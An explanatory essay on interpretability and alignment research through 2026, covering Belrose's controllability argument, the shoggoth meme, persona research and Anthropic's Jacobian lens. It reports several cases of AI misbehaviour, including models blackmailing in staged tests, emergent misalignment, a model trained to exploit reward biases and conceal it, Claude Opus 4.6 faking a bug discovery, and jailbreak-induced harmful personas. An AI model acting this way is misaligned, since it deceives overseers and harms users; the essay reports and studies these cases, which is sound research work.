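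Her definition is helpful because it turns a question about a model's real goals into one that experiments can address. It also exposes a limit of gradient descent. Suppose a model's output is w × x + v × s, where s is 0 in ordinary use and 1 if the model has a chance to take power. Developers want the output to be 2x in both cases, but can't include the second case in training. The slope for v is 2 × (output − target) × s, which is always 0 when s is 0. If v starts at −5, training can bring w to 2 and leave v at −5. When x is 1, the model then correctly outputs 2 if s is 0, but outputs −3 if s is 1.

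In real training, unused weights often shrink, because many developers reduce every weight slightly at each step. At 1% a step, the size of v would fall from 5 to about 0.03 in 500 steps. Belrose and Pope make a similar argument when they say that training will dismantle the circuits behind a murder plot and use them for something else. But a plot in a capable model wouldn't need its own circuit. It could use the same skills in planning and predicting people that the model uses in its work, which training would tend to preserve. So mathematics alone doesn't determine whether bad behaviour fades when training never provokes it.

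Evidence from Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 partly supports each side. The company largely corrected the excessive obedience of early versions of Claude Opus 4 without first having to explain the model's circuits, which is how Belrose said the feedback loop would work. The blackmail tests are less encouraging, because training only on ordinary chat had little effect on the model's behavior in tasks involving tools.

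Belrose could reply that developers can add the missing situations to training, and that the wide differences between the models Anthropic compared show how much training can change. This reply works well for blackmail, which researchers can stage, but less well for a real chance to take power, because they can only simulate one and models increasingly recognise simulations. Her remark that it was hard to imagine GPT-4 being much better aligned also looks much weaker now. She had reasonably set jailbreaks aside as cases where a user manipulates the model. But nobody asked the models in Anthropic's tests to blackmail anyone, and GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4, usually did so anyway.

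### Systems smarter than people

A commenter in the forum discussion *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* argued that people could have no direct insight into a mind more intelligent than their own, so a superintelligent system would always be a black box. This misses Belrose's argument, because backpropagation works the same way however intelligent the network is. The difficulty is in choosing the score that training optimizes. If a system writes a proof or a plan that no person can judge, the raters may reward a convincing mistake, and gradient descent will efficiently train the system to make more of them.

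Belrose's answer is to have each generation of AI help people align the next. If progress is gradual, each new system is only modestly more powerful than the well-tested ones that check it. She and Pope thought this could continue indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability. But errors can build up over many steps. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving the right aims, and failures were permanent, the chance of no failures would be about 90% after ten handovers and about 50% after seventy. People might improve these odds by noticing and repairing some failures, unless the failed system was also doing the checking.

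Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, accepted that the plan works if each generation can make the next one truly share its aims. But developers might only manage to get useful work out of a system while monitoring and other safeguards stop it from doing harm. That could be very valuable, but it wouldn't ensure that each generation shares the aims of the one before. Systems smarter than people could behave well wherever people were able to check and betray them on the first task too hard to oversee.

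Byrnes had another doubt about scaling, because the joint essay drew its evidence from language models and the most powerful future systems might learn differently. A system that kept changing its own weights as it worked, as a brain does, would no longer be quite the system its developers had tested. Belrose denied that her argument depended on language models. She said it applied wherever developers used white-box optimisation to align a system, and that they could let the system keep learning during their experiments and watch what happened. Such experiments would reveal the changes that tend to come early, but a system that worked for years in settings its developers had not foreseen could still change in ways that no experiment had covered.

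Even an easy method of control only helps if people use it, and the white-box argument doesn't address whether they will. Byrnes expects some people to deliberately build systems that pursue a goal relentlessly, to make money, win a war, or just see what happens. He would remain pessimistic about a takeover even if the technical problem had a simple solution.

Belrose's case depends most on progress being gradual. She thinks almost all of the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability, which would leave people little time to notice a fault and correct it. She expected gradual progress by default, partly because each further improvement takes disproportionately more computing. In 2026 Amodei wanted a slower pace because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. That is a reason for concern on Belrose's own terms, but it doesn't make a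 pause the right response. She predicted that hardware would keep improving during a pause, doubling in value for money every two and a half years. After a decade, developers would have chips that were 16 times better value, and when the pause ended they could make the kind of sudden jump she feared.

### The claim that the problem was "resolved"

Andreessen Horowitz claimed, as Belrose and Pope never did, that researchers could explain what models do. In a paragraph that appeared in both a letter to President Biden and evidence to the House of Lords, the firm acknowledged the black-box problem and stated that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Martin Casado of the same firm also made the claim to American senators at a bipartisan forum.

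Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders, signed the letter to Biden. According to the website of If Anyone Builds It, they recruited other supporters, including the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. LeCun's support is the most surprising because he has worked on neural networks for decades.

Nanda was expressing the usual view in the field when he called the claim false. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate" to say that people don't understand how neural networks work. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made similar admissions in 2024 or 2025. These came after the letter, but they are evidence that the problem had not been solved in 2023 either. In January 2025, more than twenty researchers, including Nanda, Lindsey and Wattenberg, published *Open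 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long account of what their field still couldn't do.

Carmack, like Casado, conceded that the statement was untrue, and said he hadn't proofread the letter. Researchers disagreed about the source of the mistake. One suggested that interpretability papers with confident titles had helped give outsiders the impression that the problem was solved or soon would be. Others replied that Anthropic's team had been clear about how much work remained, and that the firm couldn't use the papers as an excuse. Neither concession shows whether anyone at the firm knew the claim was false when the letter went out.

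The mistake mattered because both governments were deciding what to do about AI. According to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the Lords inquiry was considering what needed to happen over the next one to three years for Britain to respond to the technology's opportunities and risks. The firm's submission, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, warned that overbearing regulation could hand leadership in AI to China, and defended open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. A legislator who believed that the black-box problem was solved would have had less reason to regulate AI or to worry about models that nobody can recall after release.

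The firm also argued in the same document that university researchers can't afford to build large models and depend on open ones for their experiments. This is a better argument for open models, and it is stronger if nobody yet understands the models, because more people then need to be able to study them.

In a 2025 interview, Nanda told Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". Like Olah, he compared his field to biology. But he also said that the hope of fully understanding a model hadn't really worked out, and that he saw no realistic way for interpretability to provide the robust safety guarantees that some people want from it.

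## Whether the shoggoth picture describes language models correctly

The shoggoth meme depicts the distinction Belrose rejects, between playing a nice character and having nice goals. The monster is the model, and its smiley-face mask is the character. Clark's "creature" is a similar image, but the meme implies more specific claims about how models work, and researchers have begun to test some of them.

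### From Lovecraft's servants to a laptop sticker

In *At the Mountains of Madness*, which Lovecraft wrote in 1931, an alien species in Antarctica breeds shapeless creatures called shoggoths as slaves, and the shoggoths eventually destroy their makers' civilisation. Lovecraft gives no motive for the revolt, which Hedonic Escalator's *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* compares to a malfunction in a badly adjusted machine. The shoggoths are also mimics, with "no voice save the imitated accents of their bygone masters". This mimicry fits language models rather well, although the Lovecraft scholar S. T. Joshi told CNBC that the parallels with AI were "not very exact".

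In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, a history of the meme, Goujon and Ricci trace the comparison between AI and shoggoths to June 2015, when a computer-generated picture of a many-eyed, slug-like mass leaked from Google and a Reddit user asked whether the program had created a shoggoth. The joke was about the picture, not the network that produced it. According to Know Your Meme, the first drawing of a language model as a shoggoth appeared on 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone had posted on Twitter that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and that they had modified it to be understandable. A user called Tetraspace replied with a crude sketch of two tentacled monsters, labelled "GPT-3" and "GPT-3 + RLHF". The second had a small smiley-face mask on one tentacle.

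RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In February 2023 a user called anthrupad drew a more elaborate monster and labelled its parts with the stages of training:

- The huge body is pretraining, the long first stage of next-word prediction. Developers call the result a base model.
- A human face growing out of the body is supervised fine-tuning on a much smaller set of example answers.
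- The smiley face is RLHF, which pushes the model towards answers that raters prefer.

Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used this version to explain training in a thread viewed nearly 700,000 times. In May 2023 Kevin Roose introduced the meme to readers of the New York Times. Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023) reprints his account of seeing it on the laptop of an AI executive, who called it "the most important meme in A.I." Lambert, in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, shows stickers of the meme from a party as late as December 2025, and says it is now less about RLHF than about how little we understand these models. A member of Lightcone, the team that runs LessWrong, wrote in the forum's discussion of *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* that colleagues say "I asked shoggoth" to remind themselves they are dealing with something alien.

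### Three claims in one drawing

Tetraspace told Roose that the shoggoth stands for something that thinks in a way that humans don't understand and that is "totally different from the way that humans think." *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024) quotes passages from the article in which Tetraspace adds that this needn't mean the model is evil or sentient, only that its true nature might be unknowable. The word "unknowable" suggests the impossibility claim, though Tetraspace doesn't commit to it.

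The drawing suggests two further claims. The first is that training a model to be friendly changes only its surface, because the friendliness is a mask. The second is that a single hidden agent with its own aims uses the friendly character as a disguise, because a mask normally has a wearer. Tetraspace's explanation doesn't include a hidden agent, but people readily add one. O'Toole took the creature to be indifferent to human needs and to use the mask to pretend to care. Yudkowsky has written about what motivates "the actual shoggoth".

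Each claim could be true without the others. A process could be completely unlike human thought without wanting anything, and a con artist is friendly only on the surface but has an ordinary human mind. So a chatbot's strange mistake is evidence that it works differently from us, but very little evidence that it is plotting.

### A simulator, a pile of masks or a market

*Simulators*, which Janus published three months before the drawing, gave a rival account. Early writers on AI safety had sorted possible AI systems into agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that GPT was instead a simulator, which had learned how text tends to continue and could apply that to any character, much as the same laws of physics govern people with very different aims. On this account, a simulator can produce characters that have goals without having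 any itself.

Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* popularised the idea that language models simulate characters in January 2023 and combined it with the shoggoth meme. In it, Scott Alexander wrote that when GPT says it likes you, it is neither sincere nor lying, because it is predicting what a certain character would say. If the character were Darth Vader, GPT would threaten to destroy you. RLHF then penalises the model for simulating bad characters until it simulates only a helpful assistant. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) adds that a model never quite settles on one character, but maintains a range of possible characters whose probabilities shift as the conversation goes on.

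In March 2023 the LessWrong user Robert_AIZI asked, in *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?*, whether the model could be "masks all the way down", with no true identity behind them. He argued that a group of masks can outperform each of its members, so superhuman performance need not come from a superior mind behind the masks, as some people claim it must. Suppose a scientist can't decide between answers A and B, a doctor between A and C, and a poet between A and D. If A is right, each of them has a 1/2 chance of guessing it. Averaging their guesses gives A a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each, so a model that picks the most likely answer gets it right.

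The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. Another commenter argued that whatever simulates a genius must be at least as clever as the genius. Physics seems to be a counterexample, since it produces geniuses without being clever or wanting anything. But a model has limited computing, so unlike physics it can't work out every detail and has to select the ones that matter, which looks more like thinking.

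Gwern is right that something does the computing, but this doesn't show that it has aims. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that "the model has the goal of predicting the next word" may simply describe what the model does, or it may claim that the model represents a goal internally and uses it to guide its behavior. The shoggoth would be an agent only if the second claim were true. Robert_AIZI asked for evidence of a goal that a model pursues whichever character it plays, and nobody supplied any. *No, really, it predicts next tokens* likewise says that a predictor is under the mask, not an alien actress or a shoggoth.

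In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) accept that language models are monsters but deny that such monsters are new. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi explains that a language model condenses the chaos of everything written on the web into something people can use. He thinks it is closer to a library catalogue than to an individual mind, and counts it as a minor relative of markets, corporations and states, which also simplify and reuse what human minds produce. The price of copper, for instance, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about the metal into one number. The copper market can ruin people, but nobody supposes that it hides a true self. The comparison with markets helps correct the idea that anything vast and inhuman must have a personality. The comparison with a catalogue is weaker for models that act through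 tools, because they can do things a catalogue cannot, such as break into a company's computers.

### What happens when researchers move the mask

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the friendly character inside three openly available models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They told each model to play 275 roles and had it answer 240 questions under five instructions for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and compared them with those of the model behaving normally. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant, which sat at one extreme, close to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The other extreme included bards, ghosts and leviathans. The researchers defined an "Assistant Axis" as the direction from the average role to the default assistant.

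Shifting the models' activations away from the assistant persona made them stop identifying themselves correctly. When Alibaba's Qwen was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, its normal answer was that Alibaba had developed it. After a shift, its answer was that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger shifts produced mystical language. It is more natural to interpret these responses as other personas than as the model's true self, since the latter would imply that Qwen is really a Brazilian economist. The same caution applies to the Bing chatbot that told Roose it wanted to be "free" and "alive", which a friend of his in the industry called "glimpsing the shoggoth", because models are trained on many stories about machines that say such things.

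The researchers also applied the axis to two base models, which had no assistant training, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models then described supportive professions such as therapist more often. The assistant's friendly character therefore seems to be built largely from human types already learned from the training text. This weakens the claim that the assistant is a thin human layer over something wholly alien, though a model can represent human characters while working in a very unhuman way.

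The results partly support the meme's suggestion that friendliness is superficial. Jailbreaks that gave the models a harmful persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, while the same questions without the persona drew harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Even without a jailbreak, simulated conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature moved models away from the assistant persona, while conversations about coding and writing mostly didn't. Moving away from that persona isn't harmful in itself, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from it but only the demon was much more dangerous.

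Lu and colleagues then tried to hold the mask in place with a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum for a model's activations along the axis. If the minimum were 5, the method would raise a measurement of 3 to 5 and leave a measurement of 6 unchanged. In the two models they tested it on, it cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Developers can therefore make the friendly character more stable, although models slip out of it easily without such a method.

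### When bad training changes the character

In another experiment, published in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and their answers began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It seems at first to support the shoggoth picture, since a believer could say that a little bad training had removed the mask.

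Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a different explanation. They work at Anthropic, and think that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, while later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on insecure code is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose a model starts out 98% confident that the Assistant is careful and 2% that it is malicious. A careful assistant slips insecure code into an answer 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. One such example raises the probability of malice to about 50%, and a second raises it to about 98%. (The numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think that treating training purely as an update of this kind is somewhat too strong.)

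Unlike the torn mask explanation, this one predicts that the same training will do much less damage if the user asks for insecure code, because writing it is then no evidence of malice. Researchers tried this and the broad misbehaviour disappeared. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* reports the same result for a model that had learned to cheat, and compares the two cases to learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

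Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Wang and colleagues found that the feature in GPT-4o that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Bad training had apparently brought out a familiar kind of villain. Chen and colleagues found directions in the activations, called persona vectors, for traits such as "evil" and flattery. Both prompts and training moved models along these directions, and adding a direction to the activations produced the trait.

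### Looking for a hidden agent

None of this rules out a hidden agent. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the shoggoth plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. A "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play, falls in between. If developers trained a model to keep users talking, it might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

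One way to look for a hidden agent is to observe a model when it isn't playing the Assistant. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, and it continued them as if they were part of a data file. They treat such results as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because post-trained models usually show no more sign of consistent goals outside conversations than base models do. An agent hiding its goals might also continue the text this way, so the results are evidence only against an agent that reveals itself readily.

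The same researchers tried to draw out a secret goal from Claude Opus 4 by starting its private reasoning with a remark about not revealing one. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that any of the model's later training had encouraged this goal, so it evidently gave the secret that an AI in a story would have.

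A less expected result came from another of their tests, which used a message in which a user promised to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would ask about the probability of a dice roll, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the outcome, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and the sides swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically chose that outcome about half the time.

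The coin flip was in the user's message, so training that changed only the Assistant's lines should have left the coin fair. Dumas mentions the interpretation that the Assistant character can steer the simulator as well as be steered by it. The model itself may also have acquired preferences, or it may only have learned that its conversations seldom turn to poison. On any of these explanations, training for good behaviour affected more than the character it was meant for, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a mask that covers only the surface. The preference that appeared outside the Assistant's lines was also the Assistant's own rather than an alien one.

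This evidence has limits. Lindsey co-wrote both *The Assistant Axis* and *The Persona Selection Model*, so the two papers aren't independent. Marks and colleagues warn that what a model carries over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than what it learns later, in which case researchers would find familiar characters because those are what their tools can detect. Goals can also arise without a human character to copy, as they do in programs that learn Go without human games. The more developers train language models in this way, the more likely a hidden agent becomes. Marks and colleagues say they saw no such change during 2025, when this kind of training grew greatly, but they expect it could come.

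### What each reading would have researchers do

*Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that if there is a hidden agent, improving the Assistant's character isn't enough. Researchers would also need to look for goals that stay the same whichever character the model plays, and to test the model in settings unlike its training. They couldn't assume that the hidden agent's deceit would resemble human deceit inside the network, so they would need methods that don't start from human concepts. If the agent's nature were unknowable, all of this would fail, leaving only containment or a halt.

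If the model is a simulator without aims, safety work is easier and much of it concerns the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues recommend monitoring activations for known traits such as deception, since a model probably represents the Assistant's lies much as it represents lies in novels. They also want more stories about admirable AI systems in the training data. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to pretraining made the resulting assistant worse, and that adding good examples made it better. Small training choices also matter on this view. A developer who wants a model to keep its instructions confidential should reward "I can't say" rather than "I don't know", because "I don't know" is a lie and rewarding it teaches the model that the Assistant is a liar.

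If a model is a pile of masks, researchers could study what brings out each one, as Lu and colleagues did with conversations about emotional troubles. If it is a router, they would need to check how it chooses its characters, because every character could pass inspection while the choice between them served a harmful goal. Farrell and Shalizi's comparison would lead researchers to set the network aside and use the methods social scientists apply to markets and bureaucracies. They would ask what a model leaves out when it condenses human writing, and who gains from the result.

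The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling thought the meme described what companies spend money on. *Folk stories are never facts* quotes a 2023 passage in which he says that companies pay for a cuter mask because the network beneath is too tangled for anyone to unravel. Activation capping doesn't fit this division between mask and network, since Lu and colleagues had to look inside the network to find out how to keep the mask on.

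## How far "nobody knows how it works" holds in 2026

Activation capping works because researchers found a direction in a model's activations that has a recognisable meaning. That finding alone counts against "nobody knows how it works", if this means that nobody knows anything. People who say this may be referring to explaining, predicting or steering a model's behaviour, and by the end of 2026 researchers had got much further with some of these than with others.

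### From neurons to features

Early interpretability researchers studied networks that recognise pictures and found that some neurons, units that each output a single number, responded to recognisable things. Amodei describes one that detected cars, partly by using signals from other neurons that detected wheels lower in the picture. When he and Olah turned to language models in 2021, most of the neurons they found responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

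The reason is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a pattern across several neurons. Two neurons are enough to show how this works for three concepts:

- "rabbit" = (1, 0)
- "Texas" = (−0.5, 0.87)
- "grief" = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron outputs −0.5 for both Texas and grief, so anyone who studies it alone will be puzzled. Multiplying each neuron's output by the corresponding Texas number and adding the results gives about 1 if the concept is Texas and about −0.5 if it is either of the others. This check is less reliable when several concepts are present together. Texas and grief add up to (−1, 0), and the check for Texas then gives only 0.5.

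Sparse autoencoders, a technique borrowed from signal processing, search for such patterns without researchers having to specify them in advance. They rebuild a model's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large set, and many of these directions, called features, match concepts. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

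If he is right, Anthropic had found at most 3% of them. The billion is a guess, though, and the 30 million depends partly on how many directions researchers tell the tool to use. Features also differ in importance, and a model doesn't need the one for music that expresses discontent to answer a question about Texas. Even a complete list of concepts wouldn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer.

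### Explaining particular answers

The demonstration that Yudkowsky applauded, in which Llama ranked 9.11 above 9.9, used descriptions of every neuron in the model, which Choi, Huang and colleagues released in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the Transluce team recorded which text activated each neuron most strongly and trained another AI to summarise the results in English. By automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. When Llama made its mistake, the researchers could look up the most active neurons, especially at the word "bigger", and they found the associations with dates and Bible verses.

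This explained the mistake well enough to correct it, but not how Llama compares decimals correctly or how an association with Bible verses affects the comparison. Yudkowsky adds that knowing roughly what millions of activations relate to is different from knowing everything that one of them means.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how features affect one another. Researchers call a group of features that work together a circuit. When given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Austin". It might have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. To find out, the team built an imitation of Haiku with features in place of most of its neurons, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the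 answer. The imitation used both methods. Its "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", but the "Dallas" features also contributed to "Austin" directly.

An imitation can reach the same answer in a different way, so the researchers tested Haiku itself:

- When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals.
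- When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.
- When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The California test is the most convincing, because we would not expect a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin to answer Sacramento. For this one sentence, researchers could explain the model's answer, predict how it would change and then change it.

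They also found that Haiku plans its rhymes. It followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. Suppressing these features and strengthening one for "green" affected the final word only if the researchers did it at the line break.

These examples are successes that Lindsey and colleagues selected. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in about half of the poems. Even a successful trace covers only a small part of what happens in the model, so the quarter figure doesn't measure how much of the model they understood. The method also doesn't explain the model's attention, which moves information from one word to another. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post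 about the research, says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do."

### Reading words that a model doesn't write

In July 2026 Anthropic published a cheaper method, which looks for activations that make a model likely to say a particular word, either now or later. Its inventors, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call it the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of slopes. For each layer of the network, it works like this:

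1. Run the model on 1,000 ordinary prompts, and use backpropagation to find how a small change in the layer's activations would change the network's final activations, at the same word and at every later one.
2. Average all these slopes into one table, J.
3. For a new prompt, multiply the layer's activations by J, then apply the model's own last step, which turns final activations into a score for every word.
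4. Read the words with the highest scores.

The averaging separates what a pattern means from what the model is doing with it at that moment. Suppose that strengthening some pattern raises the score for "spider" by 2 in each of three contexts. It raises the score for "eight" by 3 in a context about counting legs, and by 0 in the other two. The averages are 2 for "spider" and 1 for "eight", so the lens labels the pattern "spider". (The numbers are invented.)

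The lens often finds words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared partway through the network, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also replaced "France" with "China" inside the network while Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same replacement changed the answers to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan", so all four calculations use one shared pattern.

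The patterns that the lens can detect make up less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. When researchers removed the strongest of them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions roughly as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Claude must therefore also use information about the language that the lens doesn't detect, and it does most of its ordinary writing this way.

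In an external check of this work, Neel Nanda and two junior researchers replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda reported the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives an approximate view of it.

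Nanda also considered simpler explanations. A model that names the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital and reach Paris in a single step, without going through "France". If so, replacing the pattern for France should work about as well as replacing the pattern for Paris. In Claude, replacing the pattern for France worked significantly better in the layers where the model seems to do this reasoning, which counts against the simpler explanation. On some of the prompts Nanda tried with Qwen, the two replacements worked about equally well, so those prompts don't rule it out.

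Anyone can now try the lens on open models through Neuronpedia (2026), a free interpretability platform, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* takes readers through a small example. Wider use should help show how common the failures are. Gurnee and colleagues say that some readings make no sense to them, and that the lens can name only concepts for which the model has a single word or word fragment. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question about spiders or to a story about eight people afraid of spiders.

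Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables in a model's calculation and finding the algorithm that computes them, and the lens finds only variables. When the researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied out an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". This reveals the steps, but not how Claude squares a number. Yudkowsky and Soares say most interpretability research has this limitation, because it examines what an AI is thinking, not the harder question of why.

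### Looking for a planted flaw

Finding a fault that nobody has described is harder than explaining a known answer. In 2025, Amodei cited an exercise that tested this harder task, in which several teams found a flaw that another team had planted. He doesn't compare the teams that used interpretability tools with teams that had none, so his account shows that the tools can help, but not how much.

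Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a model that other researchers had built for the same kind of exercise. Training had taught this model that the networks that score answers during RLHF have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and had taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Whether the researchers asked for a banana bread recipe or for 17 times 23, the words "reward" and "bias" tended to appear among the lens's top 25 at the start of the model's response. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. An older tool that skips the correction for each layer missed both words.

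Nanda was "very impressed", because the original task had taken many researchers a while. But he suspects that this kind of artificial training makes a model represent the planted subject constantly, in which case a natural flaw might be harder to see. The researchers also knew which two words to count. Someone who didn't would have had to notice them in a list made up largely of words like "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

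Anthropic has also used the lens on incidents from its tests of Claude. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked it to find a bug in some code. It failed, and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" before its text had mentioned any deception. Anyone who read the whole transcript could see what Opus had done, so in this case the lens mainly provided an earlier warning.

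The lens was more useful for a puzzling incident in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. A tester had given the model invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Opus ignored them and described made-up progress in interpretability. While Opus was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that Opus had classified them as a prompt injection, meaning text that someone plants to manipulate a model. Nanda says this explanation wouldn't have occurred to him on first reading. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations but worse at confirming them, and to produce many false positives and miss some important things.

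### What tests can predict without an explanation

Researchers can predict a good deal about a model's behaviour from tests alone, without knowing its mechanisms. In the blackmail scenario, the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no threats in 180 runs, 30 on each of six prompts. If its true rate of blackmail were 1.65%, the chance of 180 clean runs would be (1 − 0.0165)^180, or about 5%. We can therefore be fairly confident that the rate on similar prompts is below about 1.7%, though slightly less confident than the calculation implies, because the runs used only six different prompts. Researchers would need about three million clean runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

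Tests like this are good at predicting common behaviour and comparing models, provided that the models meet similar conditions in use. The lens gave evidence that one condition might differ. It showed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet was reading the emails, and in 71% of runs Sonnet wrote that the scenario was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for 28 such words and word fragments, Sonnet mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. It still refused in the large majority, for instance on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

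Nanda is cautious about this result. Removing the pattern for "fake" may only stop the model from writing the word, and what a model writes affects what it does next. He still expects that recognising the test makes some difference, because before the change Sonnet did not blackmail anyone in the about 52 runs where it never mentioned a test. If leaving out the remark were enough to cause blackmail 7% of the time, we would expect about four cases in those runs.

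Looking inside the model therefore improved a prediction that researchers would otherwise have based on behaviour alone. But they had to get the 7% figure by running the altered model 180 times and counting, rather than by reading it from the activations. They also cannot predict which calculations will use the patterns that the lens can read. They warn that a bad habit might become so well practised that it bypasses these patterns, as Claude's Spanish does.

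### Steering with a partial explanation

"Nobody knows how it works" is most misleading when people take it to mean that nobody can change what a model does. Some methods for changing a model's behavior now come from theories about its internals. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model's reasoning uses internal patterns for words it might output, then training it to describe its conduct differently should change the conduct. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on how to respond if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but never on the task itself.

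They then gave it 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks so that a law firm could charge more. On a scale where 1 means fully promoting the deception, its average score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. On a separate test of whether it would present made-up material as real, its score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing patterns related to ethics and reflection raised this score to 0.22, so those patterns seem to account for most of the improvement. The same step raised the role-play score only to 0.23, and much of the improvement there remains unexplained.

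Nanda thought this experiment was very cool, but said other theories about how models work could also have inspired it. The researchers don't yet know how widely the method works. Developers can evidently steer a model with a partial explanation, or with none, as Belrose argued, but they still have to test whether the change lasts in new situations.

### Why researchers still admit ignorance

Leo Gao's remark that people don't understand neural networks dates from 2024, before most of these results, so it is weak evidence about the position in 2026. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would require new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. An Axios column about companies' efforts to understand their own models quotes him alongside Sam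 Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that no one fully understands the consequences of AI becoming extremely capable. Altman's remark tells us little about whether researchers can explain a model's answers. Hubinger's is more relevant, and it is compatible with everything researchers have learned, because the difficulty of auditing models can grow faster than the tools improve.

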